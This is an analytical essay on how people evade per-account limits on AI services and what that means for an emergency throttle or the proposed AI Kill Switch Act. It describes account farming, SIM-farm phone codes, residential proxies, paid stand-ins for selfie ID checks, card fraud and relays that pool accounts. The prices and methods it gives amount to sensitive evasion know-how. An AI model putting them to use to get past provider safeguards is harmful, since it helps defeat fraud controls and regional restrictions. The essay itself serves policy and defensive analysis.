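# How users evade per-account AI usage limits, and what this means for an emergency throttle

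## What a usage limit counts and what an emergency throttle needs from it

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic limit how much each customer may use their models. They do this to ration scarce computing power, reduce fraud and, where the limits are set by country, exclude some customers altogether. Some customers evade the limits by opening several accounts, sharing or stealing credentials, buying from unauthorised resellers, or taking their work to another company. In ordinary times this is mostly a commercial problem for the companies. It would become a public problem if a government, or a company in an emergency, wanted to reduce total AI use within hours or days, because the most readily available tool is the same per-customer limit that people already evade.

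### What the limits count

Usage limits apply to inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Providers measure inference in tokens, the fragments of text (a short word, or a piece of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. Customers reach the model through an account. A subscription charges a flat monthly fee for use of the provider's own apps, up to some allowance. Pay-per-token access charges for every token and is mostly used by software. A developer's program sends requests through an application programming interface (API) with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can spend the account's money. An account's quota is the amount of use the provider allows it in a given time.

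Some limits work over minutes. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for its Claude API, a customer on the lowest standard tier may send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and may receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute. On the highest standard tier the figures are 13,000, 10 million and 2 million. The allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, a scheme engineers call a token bucket. If the bucket holds at most B and refills at a rate r, a customer can use no more than B + rt over any period of length t. This limits speed, but limits total use only loosely. An account running nonstop at the lowest tier's output limit would produce about 17 billion tokens in thirty days. In practice, a monthly spending limit would stop it long before then. That limit is $500 on the lowest tier, $1,000 on the middle one and $200,000 on the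 highest.

Subscriptions limit usage over periods of hours and weeks. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a $100-a-month subscription with a five-hour limit, a weekly limit across all models and a separate weekly limit for Fable, one of its model families. Anthropic describes the allowance as five times that of the smaller Pro plan. How quickly a subscriber uses it up depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the effort setting.

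A regional restriction is in effect a quota of zero for people in certain places, or for companies based in or controlled from them. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and a customer who uses the service from anywhere else, or offers it to others there, risks being blocked or suspended. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, even a traveller who opened an account at home may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country.

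Customers who are willing to pay can get past most of these limits, apart from the regional rules. Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits* explains that a subscriber who has bought usage credits can continue after reaching the session or weekly limit. An API customer can ask for a higher tier. Anthropic's input limits also exclude, by default, any text that the system has recently processed and stored. If four-fifths of the input comes from that store, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million. These allowances are consistent with the stated purposes of a commercial limit, which are to prevent abuse, manage capacity and spare customers accidental bills. But an emergency limit has to hold against people who would gladly pay more, so the provider would have to block credits and upgrades as well as lower the quota.

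### One party, many accounts

A per-account limit may cover many people or only part of one person's usage. One API account may belong to a company whose app has a million users, and one person may hold several accounts. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* allows three Claude accounts per phone number, and OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* gives the same maximum when phone numbers are verified for an account's first API key. Three Max subscriptions on one number would cost $300 a month and provide fifteen times the Pro allowance.

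A party that holds n accounts, each with a quota of q, can use n × q in total, or the sum of the quotas if they differ. Creating more API keys does not raise this total, because Anthropic applies its limits to the customer's whole organisation, but creating more organisations does. How many a party needs depends on which limit it wants to exceed. Five accounts on Anthropic's lowest standard tier match one account on the highest tier in tokens per minute for Opus 5.5, but matching its monthly spending limit would take 400.

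If a provider halves the per-account quota q, a party that doubles its number of accounts n keeps the same total quota. So the limit holds only if one more account costs the party more than the extra use is worth. Opening or buying accounts in bulk to control all their quotas is called account farming, and its cost matters much more to an emergency limit than the exact value of q.

Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the Sybil problem, after a term Douceur introduced in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper discusses peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store one another's files or check one another's work. Such a network might copy a file to several machines so that no single bad one can lose it, but this fails if the several machines are really one machine under several names. Douceur separates the entity (the actual participant) from the identity (the name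 it uses), and asks how a participant who sees only messages could know that two identities belong to two different entities. If nobody can vouch for anyone, the only direct test is to demand something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at the same time.

He proves four short results about such tests:

- An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants.
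- If the tests do not all happen simultaneously, there is no upper bound at all. The entity spends its resources on passing one test, frees them, and spends them again on the next.
- If accepted identities may vouch for newcomers, a large enough group of cheats can bring in as many invented identities as it likes.
- If the honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest cheat can multiply itself, by presenting a different identity to each group of them.

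Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority to certify identities, except where everyone has nearly equal resources and all the testing happens at once. He proves the four lemmas, but his claim that no large real system meets those conditions is a judgement, though it is hard to think of one that does.

An AI provider is better placed than a peer in Douceur's network, because it issues the accounts and can refuse them. But it usually doesn't know who is behind them, and relies on others to identify people, such as the phone companies that hand out numbers. Douceur warned that a change in an outside system like this, made for unrelated reasons, can undo the protection. His first two results also apply fairly well here. The resource that matters is money, so a party that can pay for a hundred phone numbers and a hundred subscriptions can look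 like a hundred customers. And a check done only at sign-up has the same weakness as tests done at different times, since whatever passed it once can pass it again. The three-account rule is a partial remedy, because it limits how many times a phone number can be reused. To control fraud, Anthropic also starts many new API customers below its standard limits and raises their limits as the account builds a history. That makes q small for new accounts, and presumably makes old ones worth more to a farmer.

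*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with showing that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that he gave no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale. The certifying authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

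### Two designs for an emergency throttle

An emergency throttle is a temporary, deliberate cut in how much AI inference is served, short of a shutdown. There are two basic ways to build one.

A per-account cap lowers the quota of each account. Providers could do this quickly, since they already enforce quotas, and Anthropic reserves the right to impose further limits on subscribers at its discretion. If account i wants to use dᵢ and every account has the quota q, total use is the sum of min(dᵢ, q) over all accounts, so lowering q affects only the accounts that were using more than the new quota. Suppose a provider has 90 accounts that use 1 unit a day and 10 that use 50, for a total of 590 units. A cap of 25 reduces the total to 340. The heavy users can then recover all 250 lost units by opening ten more accounts, and someone might also borrow or rent the 2,160 units that the 90 light accounts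 leave unused.

An aggregate cap limits the total usage a provider serves across all accounts. Opening more accounts cannot raise that total, but it can change who gets it. If the provider divides a total Q equally among N accounts, a party with n of them receives nQ/N, at the expense of customers with one account each. Sybil accounts therefore make the allocation less fair without undoing the cut in total usage. The provider also needs a rule for deciding whose requests to refuse, which a per-account cap supplies automatically. An aggregate cap at one company does not stop its customers from moving to another.

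Anthropic already applies ramp limits, which let a customer's per-minute use of a model rise only one step at a time above its recent peak. In the first minutes of either design, these limits would delay traffic that suddenly shifted onto idle spare accounts. They would not stop it, because the permitted level keeps rising towards the ordinary rate limit. They also do not apply to requests that customers submit in batches for later processing.

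A provider could impose a throttle on itself, or a government could order one. A government-ordered throttle has a near precedent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Anthropic disabled two models for all customers on 12 June 2026, after receiving a US export-control directive to suspend access by foreign nationals. One would expect such a broad cutoff if a provider cannot readily tell its users' nationalities.

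A bill before Congress would create a more general power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop their systems, and would let the department order a company to act in an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control, and they count only if they occur outside structured testing. This condition is narrower than the sponsors' announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026),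 which described the target by its capability, as a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill covers systems that would take more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

The bill lists throttling of the inference rate, user access and the allocation of computing power among the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take. Limits on the overall inference rate or on computing power would be an aggregate cap, while limits on user access could work as a per-account cap. The bill does not specify which kind to use. The clause on emergency orders instead lists blunter actions: stopping inference, ending access, suspending particular accounts or users, and shutting down. Since an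 order must be proportionate and "may include" those actions, it seems that it could also require a throttle, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* interprets the bill that way too. An order would go to the company at issue, so its competitors could still serve the customers it turns away. As of 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu hoped to pass it before the Congress ended in early January.

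### Who evades limits

People evade limits for different reasons and would probably react differently to a throttle. Heavy users want more than their account allows. Today many of them can buy credits or a higher tier, so a second account is mainly a way to keep paying the flat price. If a throttle closed those options, extra accounts would be one of the few ways left to keep working, so heavy users would probably be the fastest-growing group of evaders in an emergency.

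People and companies in excluded regions want access of any kind. Those who have it are already evading a limit, so they would not need to learn anything new when a throttle began. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that companies from such regions kept using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Bargain hunters, by contrast, could buy from the provider but prefer to pay less. They split a subscription or use a relay, an unauthorised reseller that forwards customers' requests to a provider through its own pool of accounts. If a throttle made that access scarce and expensive, some of them would presumably give up, because they came only for the low price.

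Rival laboratories want the answers as training data for their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting data through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that finds such a network cannot easily tell which kind of evader it would be cutting off.

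## How accounts are opened in bulk

The simplest way around a per-account limit is to pay for several accounts. Xiaopai Liu, a Chinese entrepreneur whose company runs an AI image generator, usually needs the allowance of six or seven Claude Max subscriptions for his work. He told the journalist Francis Cheng, who investigated the trade in Claude accounts for the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026, that he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. He had opened some himself and bought others from account sellers. For a while, he bought another whenever he lost one.

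Liu's seven Max subscriptions cost $700 a month at the starting price of $100 each. He says that some of the problems he works on would stump even a programmer who earns 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) a month. If Anthropic halved every account's allowance, he would need about seven more subscriptions. He would presumably pay the extra $700 a month, which is still far less than that salary, if he could get the accounts. Each account is harder for him to open because he lives in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. Someone with the same needs in a supported country could register seven accounts on three phone numbers and would hardly need the suppliers described below.

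Buying accounts is less reliable than opening them. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher whom Cheng also interviewed, paid an online shop 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Max account. When he first tried to sign in to the Google account that came with it, Google told him the password had already been changed. He never got access to Claude and was still waiting for his refund when Cheng's article appeared.

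### What a bulk seller has to supply

Someone opening hundreds or thousands of accounts needs an email address, a phone number, often a payment card, and an internet connection from a plausible place for each one. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the businesses that supply these to unauthorised resellers. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other firms sell them access to phone numbers, foreign cards and network connections. Qian's evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research. She finds that almost nobody runs the whole supply chain, so a provider that shuts down one reseller leaves its suppliers in business.

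An email check confirms that an applicant can read mail at one address. It can't show how many other addresses the applicant has, so the AI provider depends on the email company to limit them. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), a survey of online account shops by a company that tracks internet domains, calls the big email providers' fraud prevention "notoriously lax". It suggests that they tolerate fake accounts because these inflate their growth figures, which is plausible but hard to prove. One shop in the survey sold Gmail accounts for 6.6 to 9.9 yuan (roughly $1 to $1.40). Resellers have also registered Claude accounts with bulk addresses left over from cryptocurrency ventures, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, an Indian newspaper's summary of Korean and American reporting.

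Older accounts cost more because they get past the filters that services apply to new ones. DomainTools found a shop that charged $9 for a new account on the social network X and $20 for an old one. Farmers therefore leave some accounts unused for months before selling them. If AI accounts follow the same pattern, some of the accounts for sale on the first day of a throttle would have been opened long before.

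To confirm that a human is signing up, services text the applicant a code and check that they can read it. Anthropic allows three accounts per phone number, so this check also roughly limits the number of accounts per person. But sellers operate farms of thousands of SIM cards and will receive a code on a customer's behalf for a small fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of these fees in December 2025, alongside a paper in *Science*. The index collects daily asking prices and stock from several large sellers, covering more than 500 platforms in almost every country. Its averages are weighted by the number of codes on offer.

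From July 2024 to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but only $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices also vary by platform, at about 8 cents for Meta, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. COTSI's *Methodology*, which documents the Cambridge index, gives about 50 cents as the typical price and lists OpenAI and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), among the platforms tracked. The published averages omit OpenAI, but its codes probably don't cost much more than WhatsApp's.

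These are asking prices, and many codes fail. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. One working code costs p/s on average if each code costs p and works with probability s, and the buyer also pays for failures. At the American average of $0.26, that is about $1.24 with the worse seller and at most $0.29 with the better one. The researchers attributed much of the difference to the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise many of the cheap virtual numbers that companies buy by the thousand, but can hardly distinguish a physical SIM card in a farm from an ordinary customer's.

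One SIM card can receive verification codes for hundreds of platforms, so a seller can keep earning money from a number after it has been used for three Claude accounts. This probably makes Anthropic's limit of three accounts per number cheaper to get around than it would be if those accounts had to cover the full cost of the card.

A throttle would suddenly raise demand for codes, and the index gives some idea of how prices might respond. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns were buying local numbers because other users of these apps can see them. They found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where a foreign number works just as well. AI accounts are more like Facebook accounts, since a farmer can presumably use numbers from any supported country.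 But a throttle would be a much larger shock than an election, because millions of people would want their lost allowance back.

Governments can remove some of the supply of phone numbers. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. Sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

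A card check tests whether the issuing bank approves the charge and, in Anthropic's case, whether the billing address fits. Qian mentions card merchants who let people in China pay foreign companies. Cheng found brokers in Indonesia who gave recruits an email address and a payment card for each account they opened, though some of the cards didn't work. Neither Qian nor Cheng gives a price for a card. Cards may well be harder to get in bulk than phone codes, because banks lose money on bad customers and phone companies mostly don't, but there is little evidence either way.

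The provider can also check a sign-up's network address, which shows roughly which country the connection comes from, whether it belongs to a data centre or a household, and how many other sign-ups have used it. Sellers of residential proxies route a customer's traffic through ordinary home connections. Okta, which sells login and identity software, points out in an August 2026 study that these addresses often have no history of abuse, and that blocking them risks blocking real households. SIM farms offer a similar service over mobile networks.

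Some farmers are less careful. Okta describes an AI video company whose free trial drew over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 network addresses, or about 420 per address. Okta doesn't report how many succeeded. It dates the attempts from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026 but calls the activity recent, so 2023 may be a misprint for 2026. The rate would be about 93 attempts a day over three years, or about 3,500 a day over one month. Many of the email addresses came from disposable domains, which cost little or nothing. DomainTools lists other signs of bulk registration, such as forms completed impossibly fast, identical hardware and predictable email names.

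Anthropic also asks some customers for an identity document and a live selfie. Account sellers get past this check by paying people in poorer countries to complete it.

### Free credits

Many accounts come with some free use, and farmers open them to collect it. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, said in May 2026 that people who sign up to steal tokens make up one in six new customers at AI firms (Fortune, 2026). Stripe sells software that detects this kind of fraud, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The figure also counts sign-ups, and fake customers on free trials may account for much less than a sixth of use. Still, Fortune reports that the abuse raised one startup's cost of acquiring a customer to $500 and that some firms have ended their free trials.

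Suppose a credit buys use worth V at list price, and a reseller can sell that use for a fraction d of list price. Farming the credit is profitable only if opening the account costs less than d × V. Qian reports that resellers in China often charge about 10% of list price, which gives the following values.

| Free credit | Value at list price | Resale income at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API sign-up (Qian) | $5 | $0.50 |
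| New AWS account (Okta) | $100, or $200 after further account activity | $10–20 |
| Anthropic startup programme (Okta) | $25,000–100,000 | $2,500–10,000 |
| Google Cloud startup programme (Okta) | up to $350,000 | up to $35,000 |

On these numbers, Anthropic's $5 credit is barely worth collecting. It would pay for a phone code but not for a Gmail account at the prices DomainTools found, so it attracts only farmers with very cheap inputs. Cloud credits leave more room for profit. Startup credits are worth so much that someone could spend weeks on a convincing false application, but having to apply makes them difficult to collect by the thousand. Discounts for students and companies are another source of cheap use, according to Qian, and one shop in DomainTools' survey sold university email accounts.

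Okta found a reseller that openly told customers on its website that it pooled AWS accounts with free credit, sent their Claude requests through these accounts, and charged 5–15% of the official price. Amazon gives new AWS accounts US$100 in credit, which can be spent on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude and other models. Okta thinks the reseller's AWS accounts were probably registered fraudulently. A status page that the operators had accidentally left public showed 881 registered users, of whom 872 were active.

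The number of users doesn't show how much inference they bought, but if each active user consumed $100 worth a month at list price, the reseller would need 872 new $100 credits every month, or about 29 accounts a day. It probably couldn't buy these accounts at retail, because DomainTools found a shop selling AWS accounts for $30, $45 and $70, while a $100 credit earns this reseller only $5–15. So it must either open accounts itself, buy them wholesale, or find accounts with more credit on them. DomainTools suspects the three prices reflect different amounts of credit or computing quota.

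A second reseller in Okta's study had fewer than 1,000 users and claimed to rely on startup credits. An example response in its documentation included an identifier typical of Google's cloud platform, but it didn't appear when Okta tested the service, so it's unclear where the reseller gets its access. Okta found more than half a dozen such services on underground forums and messaging platforms, and believes that Chinese-language sellers are more numerous and much larger.

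Sign-up credits run out, so a farm that depends on them has to keep opening accounts. A free tier renews, so a farmer with n free accounts can collect n allowances every day or month for as long as the accounts survive. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 open-source programs that turn free access to AI products into an API for other software. It traced 1,588 routes from these programs to 64 AI services, and 304 of the routes (19.1%) could select or rotate among several accounts. In April 2026, the maintainer of one such program warned that operators were registering accounts in bulk at the Chinese company DeepSeek and relaying other people's requests through them.

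Most of the projects (93%) date from 2026, so the practice appears to be growing quickly. However, most attract hardly any interest. The median project had one star, which is a bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars. Hou and colleagues also read the terms of 62 services and found that 35 restrict multiple accounts or repeated claims of free benefits. The other 27 do not mention either, although most prohibit something else that these programs do.

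In an emergency, a provider could immediately suspend its free credits and trials without reducing any paying customer's allowance. That would remove this part of the farmers' supply at that provider, except for credits issued by another company. Anthropic, for example, could not cancel credits issued by Amazon.

### Stolen cards and reversed payments

Some account farmers use paid accounts without paying for them. Vectoral's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* describes resellers who use stolen cards, and others who use the service and then file chargebacks, which are requests for the card issuer to reverse a payment. By then the provider has already run the model and delivered the answers. A card check doesn't prevent this because the bank can approve a charge and reverse it later.

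Qian writes that resellers can add accounts bought with stolen or fraudulent cards to their pools at effectively zero cost. The reseller still has to get the card data, but the subscription price no longer matters. A spending limit still helps because it caps how much usage can be charged to one bad card, at $500 a month on Anthropic's lowest standard API tier.

It is unknown how much of the resellers' supply comes from card fraud. Qian considers the share difficult to verify, and adds that the trade in fraudulent accounts probably has some infrastructure and people in common with the milder methods. The amount of fraud would affect the forecast for a throttle, because operators who use other people's money have much less reason to stop opening accounts than operators who pay full price.

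### What limits the supply

Getting an account through sign-up is a small part of the cost of a paid subscription. An email account at $1.40 and a phone code at $0.50 add less than 2% to the first month of a $100 Max plan. Even with a card and a residential connection, the subscription would probably remain the largest expense. Stricter email or phone checks would therefore do little to deter someone willing to pay for Max. They would do more to deter farmers of free credits, for whom sign-up is nearly the whole cost. Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device, and says it has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey software, and farmers have had little reason to attack a check that few services require at sign-up.

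Ready-made accounts cost more than their inputs because the seller also charges for labour and risk. HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊*, a Hong Kong news report from November 2026, found a forum seller asking 350 yuan (about $50) for a Claude Pro account and 1,300 yuan (about $200) for Max. The seller guaranteed only the first login, so a buyer whose account was later banned would have to pay again.

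An account's lifetime before a ban may therefore matter more than its price. To keep N accounts active when each lasts L days on average, an operator has to open N/L accounts a day. The reseller network that Anthropic described in 2026, with more than 20,000 accounts at once, would need about 200 new accounts a day if they lasted 100 days, and 2,000 a day if they lasted ten. A provider that bans accounts ten times sooner makes the operator open ten times as many, even if input prices stay the same.

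Nobody outside the trade seems to know what L is. Cheng found no data on how long rented Claude accounts stay active, and Liu's 20 lost accounts are undated. Providers' statistics help only a little. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation, and the nearly eightfold jump could come from more farming, better detection, more customers, or all of these. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the latest period and won 42,000. These figures don't show how many of the bans were correct, because farmers with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal.

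Setup time appears to be short. Qian writes that suppliers can easily set up a new proxy within hours of a ban, though she doesn't document a case. The Cambridge researchers found millions of phone codes in stock for Britain and the United States, so phone numbers would probably not be the first thing to run out. New API accounts would still be less useful than old ones for a while, because Anthropic starts them on lower limits. In the first days of a throttle, an operator with older accounts in reserve would therefore have a considerable advantage over one who had to register new ones.

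## How relays pool accounts and resell access

A relay's customers don't need an account with the AI provider. They sign up with the relay, receive an API key that works only there, and point their software at the relay's server instead of the provider's. In China, they pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and, as Qian explains, need neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN (a service that disguises where a connection comes from). Customers can therefore avoid the provider's phone check, card check, regional restriction and quota.

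### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai asks Claude to fix a bug. Their coding tool sends the relay the name of the model, the conversation so far, any instructions, and settings such as which tools the model may use. The message is encrypted in transit, but the relay decrypts it before sending it on over a second encrypted connection, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers*. The relay picks an account from the pool and forwards the request with that account's credentials. Anthropic checks the credentials, runs the model, charges the account, and returns the answer to the relay with a count of the tokens used. The relay then deducts its own charge from the programmer's balance and passes the answer on.

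| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The answer, and the model name and token count that the relay reports | Which account and which model produced the answer |
| Relay | The customer's network address and payments, every prompt and every answer | What happens further along, if it buys from another relay |
| Provider | The pool account, the relay's network address, and the text of prompts and answers | Who the customer is and where they are |

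The provider cannot tell apart the customers behind one account unless the relay labels them, and the usual relay software doesn't do this by default. Sun, Cai and colleagues connected five open-source relay programs to OpenAI and Anthropic (*KeyPooling*, 2026). Both companies keep recently processed text in a cache and report when they reuse it. The researchers sent a long random text as one relay customer, then again as another. With all five programs, the provider reported that the second customer's text was already in its cache, which means it was treating the two customers as one.

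A relay could also change the customer's instructions or insert harmful code into an answer. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses from relays for such additions and confirmed none. But their requests were short and harmless, so they would have missed an attack triggered only by a password or a long working session.

### Spreading requests and replacing accounts

A program called a gateway chooses which account handles each request. It spreads requests over the pool so that no account reaches its limit too early, which engineers call load balancing. If the provider refuses a request because an account has run out of quota or no longer works, the gateway can retry with another account, and the customer may notice only a short delay. In a pool of 200 accounts, losing one gives each of the others about 0.5% more work until the operator replaces it.

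Pooling also gets more use out of each account. A relay's customers don't all work at the same hours, so 200 accounts can serve many more than 200 people, and the operator can run each account much closer to its limit than an ordinary subscriber would. A per-account cap therefore affects relays more than most subscribers, at least at first. If the provider halves every quota, a light user notices nothing, but a pool already running near its limits has to cut its usage by almost half.

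Gateways have ordinary uses too. A company might run one to give its staff access to several models through a single internal key, with one bill and a fallback when a provider's service fails. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about Vectoral's investigation in July 2026, calls the two programs that relays mostly use legitimate products. Authorised aggregators also send many customers' requests through shared accounts. Sun and colleagues tested 28 model listings on OpenRouter, an aggregator that reports 10 million users. On 12 of the listings, one customer's request could reuse text that another customer had sent. So a provider can't identify a relay just from its software or from hundreds of strangers sharing an account. It needs to know whether the reseller has permission and discloses where requests go.

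Moving a conversation between accounts raises its cost. The model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. Normally the provider finds most of that text in its cache and charges much less for it. But accounts don't share caches. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organisation, and Anthropic keeps one for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. When a relay moves a conversation to a new account, the provider has to process all of it again.

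In a conversation of 50 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens, the software sends 2.55 million input tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. We assume here that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and we ignore the cost of the answers.

| How often the relay changes account | Tokens processed afresh | Tokens read from the cache | Cost, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100,000 | 2,450,000 | 345,000 |
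| Every ten turns | 300,000 | 2,250,000 | 525,000 |
| Every turn | 2,550,000 | 0 | 2,550,000 |

Switching accounts at every turn of a conversation costs more than seven times as much as never switching. A careful operator would therefore keep each conversation on one account. Qian reports that relays which rotate accounts often make their customers pay full price for text that would otherwise be nearly free.

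A throttle would make this worse, because accounts would reach their lower quotas sooner and relays would have to move conversations more often. A conversation that loses its cache also uses more of the new account's per-minute quota, because cached text doesn't count towards Anthropic's input limits. With more caches lost, each answer leaked through a relay would take more computing power than before the throttle. If the throttle were meant to free up computing power, counting leaked answers would understate how much was still being used through relays.

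### Who supplies whom

Account merchants sell accounts to pool operators, who keep the accounts working and sell their capacity. Relays give customers an interface and a payment system, and set the prices. Secondary resellers buy access from relays in bulk and repackage it for individuals on sites such as Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace. Qian also found specialists who study the provider's software to learn when its detection methods have changed. One business may do several of these jobs, and many relays run their own pools.

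When a relay closes, its suppliers stay in business and its customers can quickly find another. Qian describes public lists that rank relays by current price and uptime. Vectoral also found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a directory that raffles off API keys every day. Removing a merchant might do more damage if many relays depended on the same one, but neither study shows how concentrated the supply is.

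Individual relays often fail. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 relays, which they call shadow APIs, and four had closed by the time they finished the paper. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Chinese law requires AI services to register, but Qian writes that most small relays escape punishment and that the risk grows with the size of the business. That presumably encourages many small relays over a few large ones, and makes it harder for either the provider or the Chinese authorities to shut down many at once.

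Customers seem to have adapted to the closures. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a Chinese relay user says many programmers avoid putting money into services that might disappear at any time. A customer with a small balance loses little when a relay closes and can switch to another the same day.

There is no good count of relay customers. Vectoral estimates that the ten busiest relays it tracks together receive 3.6 million website visits a month, but visits are a poor measure of customers. One customer may visit every day to check a balance, while a program can send thousands of requests through an API key without visiting the site. Adding up the sales of different relays would also overstate the total, because a request that passes from a secondary reseller through two relays would be counted three times.

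Academic papers give another indication of how common relays are. Among papers with public code from two AI conferences in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 of which used at least one relay. By tracing the relays' addresses through other public code, they eventually found 187 papers that had used one of the 17 services, most by authors in places such as China where official access is restricted. AI researchers are unusually heavy users of these models, so the share of all customers who use relays is probably much lower than 21 in 92.

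### How relays undercut the official price

Relays in China usually charge about 1 yuan for tokens officially priced at $1, according to Qian, which is 15% of list price at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. She puts the overall range at 10–30%, and the Chinese user on LessWrong puts it at 10–20%. Qian attributes these prices to three sources of income, which people in the trade call "one fish, three meals": a margin on cheap access, cheating on what the customer receives, and the customer's data.

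Relays profit by reselling access that they get cheaply through free credits, discounts, other people's unused quota, and flat-price subscriptions divided among several customers. The LessWrong user estimates that a $200 Claude subscription, fully used, provides about $4,000 worth of tokens at API prices, so the relay pays 5 cents for each dollar of usage at list price. It can recover the $200 by selling half the allowance at 10 cents per dollar of usage, or a sixth at 30 cents. Its main risk is being banned before it recovers that money.

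By the same estimate, if Anthropic halved each account's allowance, the relay's cost would rise from 5 to 10 cents per dollar of use. An 80% cut would raise it to 25 cents, still only a quarter of the ordinary API price. Customers who could not get enough use elsewhere might well pay more than list price. A cap alone would therefore probably not price relays out of the market, but they would be limited by how quickly they could get more accounts. All this relies on an estimate by one person, who depends on relays for access to American models.

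A relay can also save money by sending a request to a cheaper model than the customer chose, or charge for more tokens than the request should have needed. Qian adds that customers tend to suspect this only when a difficult task goes badly, and that they can't easily prove it.

Relays may have a third source of income, which is selling logs of prompts and answers. Logs from coding tools contain real engineering problems, the steps a model took and the corrections a person made, so another AI developer could use them as training data. Some Chinese developers say that relays sell access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. But Qian says it is unverified whether relays systematically collect and sell logs, and to whom. She points to collections of Claude's outputs that circulate online with no clear source. These show that people share such data, but not that it came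 from relays.

Some relays charge nothing. The LessWrong user says that these exist mainly to collect training data, and that their users understand this. That would explain why they are free, but it's hearsay. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Qian's work, reports the sale of logs as fact but cautions that nobody has independently verified some of her claims.

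Qian argues that relays can charge 10% or 5% of list price only by profiting from logs. The subscription estimate makes this doubtful at 10%, where a relay could make money on access alone if it kept its accounts busy and avoided bans. At 5%, it would have to sell every token to break even, so she may be right about the cheapest sellers. Log income matters for a throttle because it could let a relay keep its prices low even when accounts became expensive.

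Vectoral found an offer that is cheaper still. One relay operator's price-comparison site listed a package with the equivalent of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At the same exchange rate, 425 yuan is about $64, so the customer pays 1.9 cents for each dollar of credit and gets about $52 of credit for each dollar spent. (Vectoral's own conversion, 13 cents of use per dollar spent, is a slip. Dividing 425 by 3,333 gives 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit.)

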